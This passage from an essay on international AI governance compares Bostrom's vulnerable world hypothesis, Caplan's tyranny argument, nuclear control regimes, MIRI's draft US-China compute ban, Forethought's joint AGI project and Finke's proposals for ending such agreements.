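The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the broadest case for such an enforcer in 2019. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white or grey balls, meaning useful or mixed technologies, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to blow up a city.

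According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. The policing would have to stop almost every individual who tried to cause a disaster, and the governance would have to make states cooperate when they would rather not. Stopping the homemade bomb would require both, because a country with perfect police would still be in danger from a neighbour with poor ones.

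Bostrom imagines that policing might have to go as far as making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, with AI monitoring the recordings and an officer stepping in when something looks suspicious. He warns that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion. A world government could also fail everywhere at once, because if a bad ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show a better way. Bostrom doesn't say whether the protection would be worth these dangers. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that critics often misread him as calling for mass surveillance in general, when he considers it necessary only against certain threats, such as a germ that one person could use to kill billions.

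*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That helps if a weapon needs a large team, but not if one person is enough. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes the better objection that an early invention, such as a fast way to make vaccines, can make a later one less dangerous. An enforcer that slowed all research might therefore delay protective inventions as well as dangerous ones.

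For now, an enforcer can police frontier AI by monitoring data centres, without making people wear cameras. But if algorithms keep improving, people may eventually be able to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, doubt that anyone could monitor every home computer and think it would be wrong to try. This is partly why they want to act early, while much narrower surveillance would still work.

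### A tyranny without neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be more dangerous than the threats it was meant to prevent. On the economics site Econlib (2005), he asks why the main totalitarian regimes did not last. Hitler's lost a war, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To survive for centuries, a regime must produce one loyal successor after another. But as long as free countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may make them want reform. A world government would have no free neighbours, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind.

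In a later piece for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He particularly fears that "overblown doomsday worries" will supply the excuse. Caplan admits the figure is a guess, and it doesn't measure how much creating a particular international body would increase the danger.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people who suffered under a world government could not move abroad. *Stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarian leaders could capture a body set up to monitor dangerous technology, but describes this as not particularly likely.

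These arguments apply most strongly to a body that has its own army or controls the most powerful AI. An inspectorate that only counts chips would leave countries free to compete, criticise one another and take in one another's refugees. But it would be hard to give it enough power to stop a large country without making it more like a government.

### How governments tried to control the bomb

The United States proposed a strong enforcer in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous step of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

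The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and set up the controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. Under each plan, the other side would have taken the first risk. If the Soviet Union had accepted Baruch's plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own weapons research while the Americans still had bombs. The US Navy tested two of them in the Pacific that July, which probably made agreement harder. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Stalin might have rejected any version, since he already had a bomb programme, which carried out its first successful test in 1949.

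The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of powerful countries. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later. The other members have no way to enforce the promise to negotiate.

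The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably made the world safer, even though it is unequal. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states but doesn't punish them, so its scientists don't have to decide whether to use force. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and look for undeclared work, and its Director General reports what they find. A board of 35 countries then votes on whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force.

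The separation has helped the agency report its findings honestly. Honest reporting can make it harder for a powerful state to lie about its reasons for attacking, but it can't stop the attack. On 7 March 2003, the agency's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. He was right, but the United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. In June 2025, the board declared that Iran had broken its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Director General said within days that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

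Politics can also protect states that break the rules. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues borrow from many of these arrangements in their draft, which MIRI published in November 2025. Anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10²² operations without permission. Larger runs would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Developers could add at most 10²³ operations of training to an existing model. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company published in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, according to Scher and colleagues. People could keep using existing models, and the enforcer could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving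 cars.

To check all this, governments would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they would take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years,

to complete a run at the legal limit. A cheat with a small hidden cluster would therefore have to be very patient. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than two months by the end of the third year.

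The draft therefore also restricts research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in these fields, track where they were employed, and place auditors inside organisations.

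A technical body would run the system under the US-China Executive Council. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, including those in other countries such as Brazil, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

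According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), if a country or company tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, in an emergency or after other measures had failed, with limited cyberattacks or military strikes. This power is broader than it looks because the draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as such an attempt. A developer that broke the limits to make a better translation program would fall into the same category as one that wanted to take over the world. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly, limit the damage and stop once the project had stopped, and the Council would review whether the attack had been necessary.

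### Who checks the two leading states?

The United States and China would check each other well. Each would have inspectors at the other's data centres, and its own spies would keep looking for hidden ones. Each would also have a strong reason to expose the other's cheating.

But nobody could overrule them if they agreed. They could grant themselves an exemption for a joint military project or keep a smaller country from training a model that competed with theirs. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body, could dismiss that person at any time, and would supply the body's regular budget. It would choose which other countries could attend its discussions, and those countries would have no vote. By default, the technical body would keep the details of its tests of new models secret, so outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a refusal was justified.

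Other countries could refuse to join, but the draft would then deny them advanced AI chips. Those that joined could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time the Council and the technical body could make sure they did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. A small country that left in protest might therefore lose its data centres, while nobody could force the United States or China to give up theirs.

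Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement opens some pathways to authoritarian rule, because a government could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled economic and military power. A ban would prevent this and give societies time to prepare. Governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and conduct extensive surveillance. To protect against abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, openness and shared control.

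The comparison is persuasive if a company would otherwise build a superintelligence and keep control of it. But Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control one with present methods, so by their own account extinction is a stronger reason for the ban than tyranny. Someone who expects AI progress to stall would see the surveillance as a new danger with little benefit. Shared control is also less reassuring when one of the two governments is already authoritarian. A Chinese researcher who had fled abroad would have good reason to fear an interview with Chinese officials, even if the host country supervised it.

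More members would make collusion harder. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all control parts of the chip supply chain, so their objections would carry weight. Scher and colleagues expect that powerful states may join the Council, but prefer to keep the number small because the agreement must adapt quickly as AI changes. Taiwan is the most awkward case because China would not accept it as an equal member. The draft suggests that Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which case it would accept inspectors but have no say.

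### A joint project instead of a ban

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries should build AGI together and keep others from building it separately. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the US-China draft. Non-members that respected the limit would get part of the profits and access to some models, while those that did not would lose all trade in AI.

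The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other founders would together have 15%. Another 10% would be set aside for all countries in good standing, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow shares, so the United States could make most decisions alone and block any it disliked. Major decisions, such as whose instructions the AI should follow or when to release it, would require two-thirds of the votes. The United States and the other founders would have just enough votes to pass these, with 67%, if they all agreed.

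Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would have

52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%

of the votes, and could take even the major decisions alone. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty attached to it omits that rule.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against the United States. The leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the project's data centres, and the model weights would be encrypted so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards might restrain an American president better than a vote would. But half the data centres would be in the United States, where soldiers could keep foreign officials away from the switches, and the encryption would be useless if someone had already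 copied the unlocked weights.

The model for this is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as an alternative to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will probably be used mainly for business. Intelsat began under temporary rules that gave the American member about 61% of the votes. The members then negotiated permanent rules, which took effect in 1973 and allowed no member more than 40%. So a dominant country gave up its majority, though about three years later than planned. But the United States risked only its control of a satellite company, which it could not have used to conquer the other members if they had insisted on their rights.

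Forethought accepts that the project would concentrate power, but prefers a group of democracies to a single government because each member would demand protection from the others. It is also wary of giving every country a vote. In a survey it cites, 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. That is a reason to prefer democracies, but 31% is still high enough that they might not stay democratic.

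### Four questions for any enforcer

| | Baruch Plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US-China draft | Joint AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger a stop? | The international authority | The IAEA's board refers a case to the Security Council | Either country's inspectors, or the technical body | Members, by a two-thirds vote |
| Who can veto it? | No one | Any of the Council's five permanent members | The United States or China, if the technical body ordered it | The United States |
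| Are the enforcers bound? | Yes, though the United States would disarm last | The five keep their weapons | Yes | No, they build what they forbid |
| How does the power end? | No end date | No end date, but members may leave | Both countries must agree | Members renegotiate within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |

The Baruch Plan had the best rule on vetoes, but it never came into force. Powerful countries rarely join a body that can punish them against their will, so they may join only if they get a veto. In that case, the key question is whether the enforcers must follow their own rules. The US-China draft does much better on this than the joint project, because the two countries would give up the technology they denied to others. An enforcer that keeps building AGI gets further ahead each time it stops a rival, as the leader does under a domestic ban that exempts it.

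Members could limit the veto without abolishing it. Under the US-China draft, either country could block a surprise inspection of its own data centres by withholding consent. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it, so a suspected country cannot stop one alone. No country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another country is politically damaging to the accuser.

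The US-China draft could also follow the IAEA's division of labour more closely. Under the draft, the technical body can both make findings and order a training run to pause, while the two countries it inspects can dismiss its head at any time. Giving the head a fixed term without dismissal, and requiring the body to publish at least a summary of every finding, would make it harder for the two governments to suppress unfavourable findings. They could still ignore a finding, but other countries would know that they had.

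### When the ban should end

In the US-China draft, every restriction continues until both countries agree to relax it. If researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely while China was two years behind, China might prefer to keep the ban and could do so by vetoing any change. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a safety field with years of success and a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor, but they leave the details open.

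Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at comparable weapons and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its aim. Such conditions are difficult to write for AI because people would try to manipulate them. For instance, if the ban ended after a few years without serious accidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause an accident. If it ended only once a particular country had joined a joint project, that country could prolong the ban by staying out.

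Finke's proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not accept them, they would have to agree on a two-year extension or let the agreement end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice rather than the 12 months in the US-China draft. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up. But the shorter notice would also give the remaining members less time to react to a member that left to race.

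The two plans differ most when the members can't agree. The US-China draft would keep the ban in place, which protects against a catastrophe but lets one country prolong the ban for selfish reasons. Finke's plan would end the ban to protect against permanent control, but the country most confident of winning a race could then restart it by blocking agreement. Members could instead decide that a deadlock would preserve the limit on training but end the interviews with researchers and the authority to attack. The research ban would then be harder to enforce. The limit on training would also have to fall as algorithms improved, and lowering it would require the agreement the members had failed to reach.
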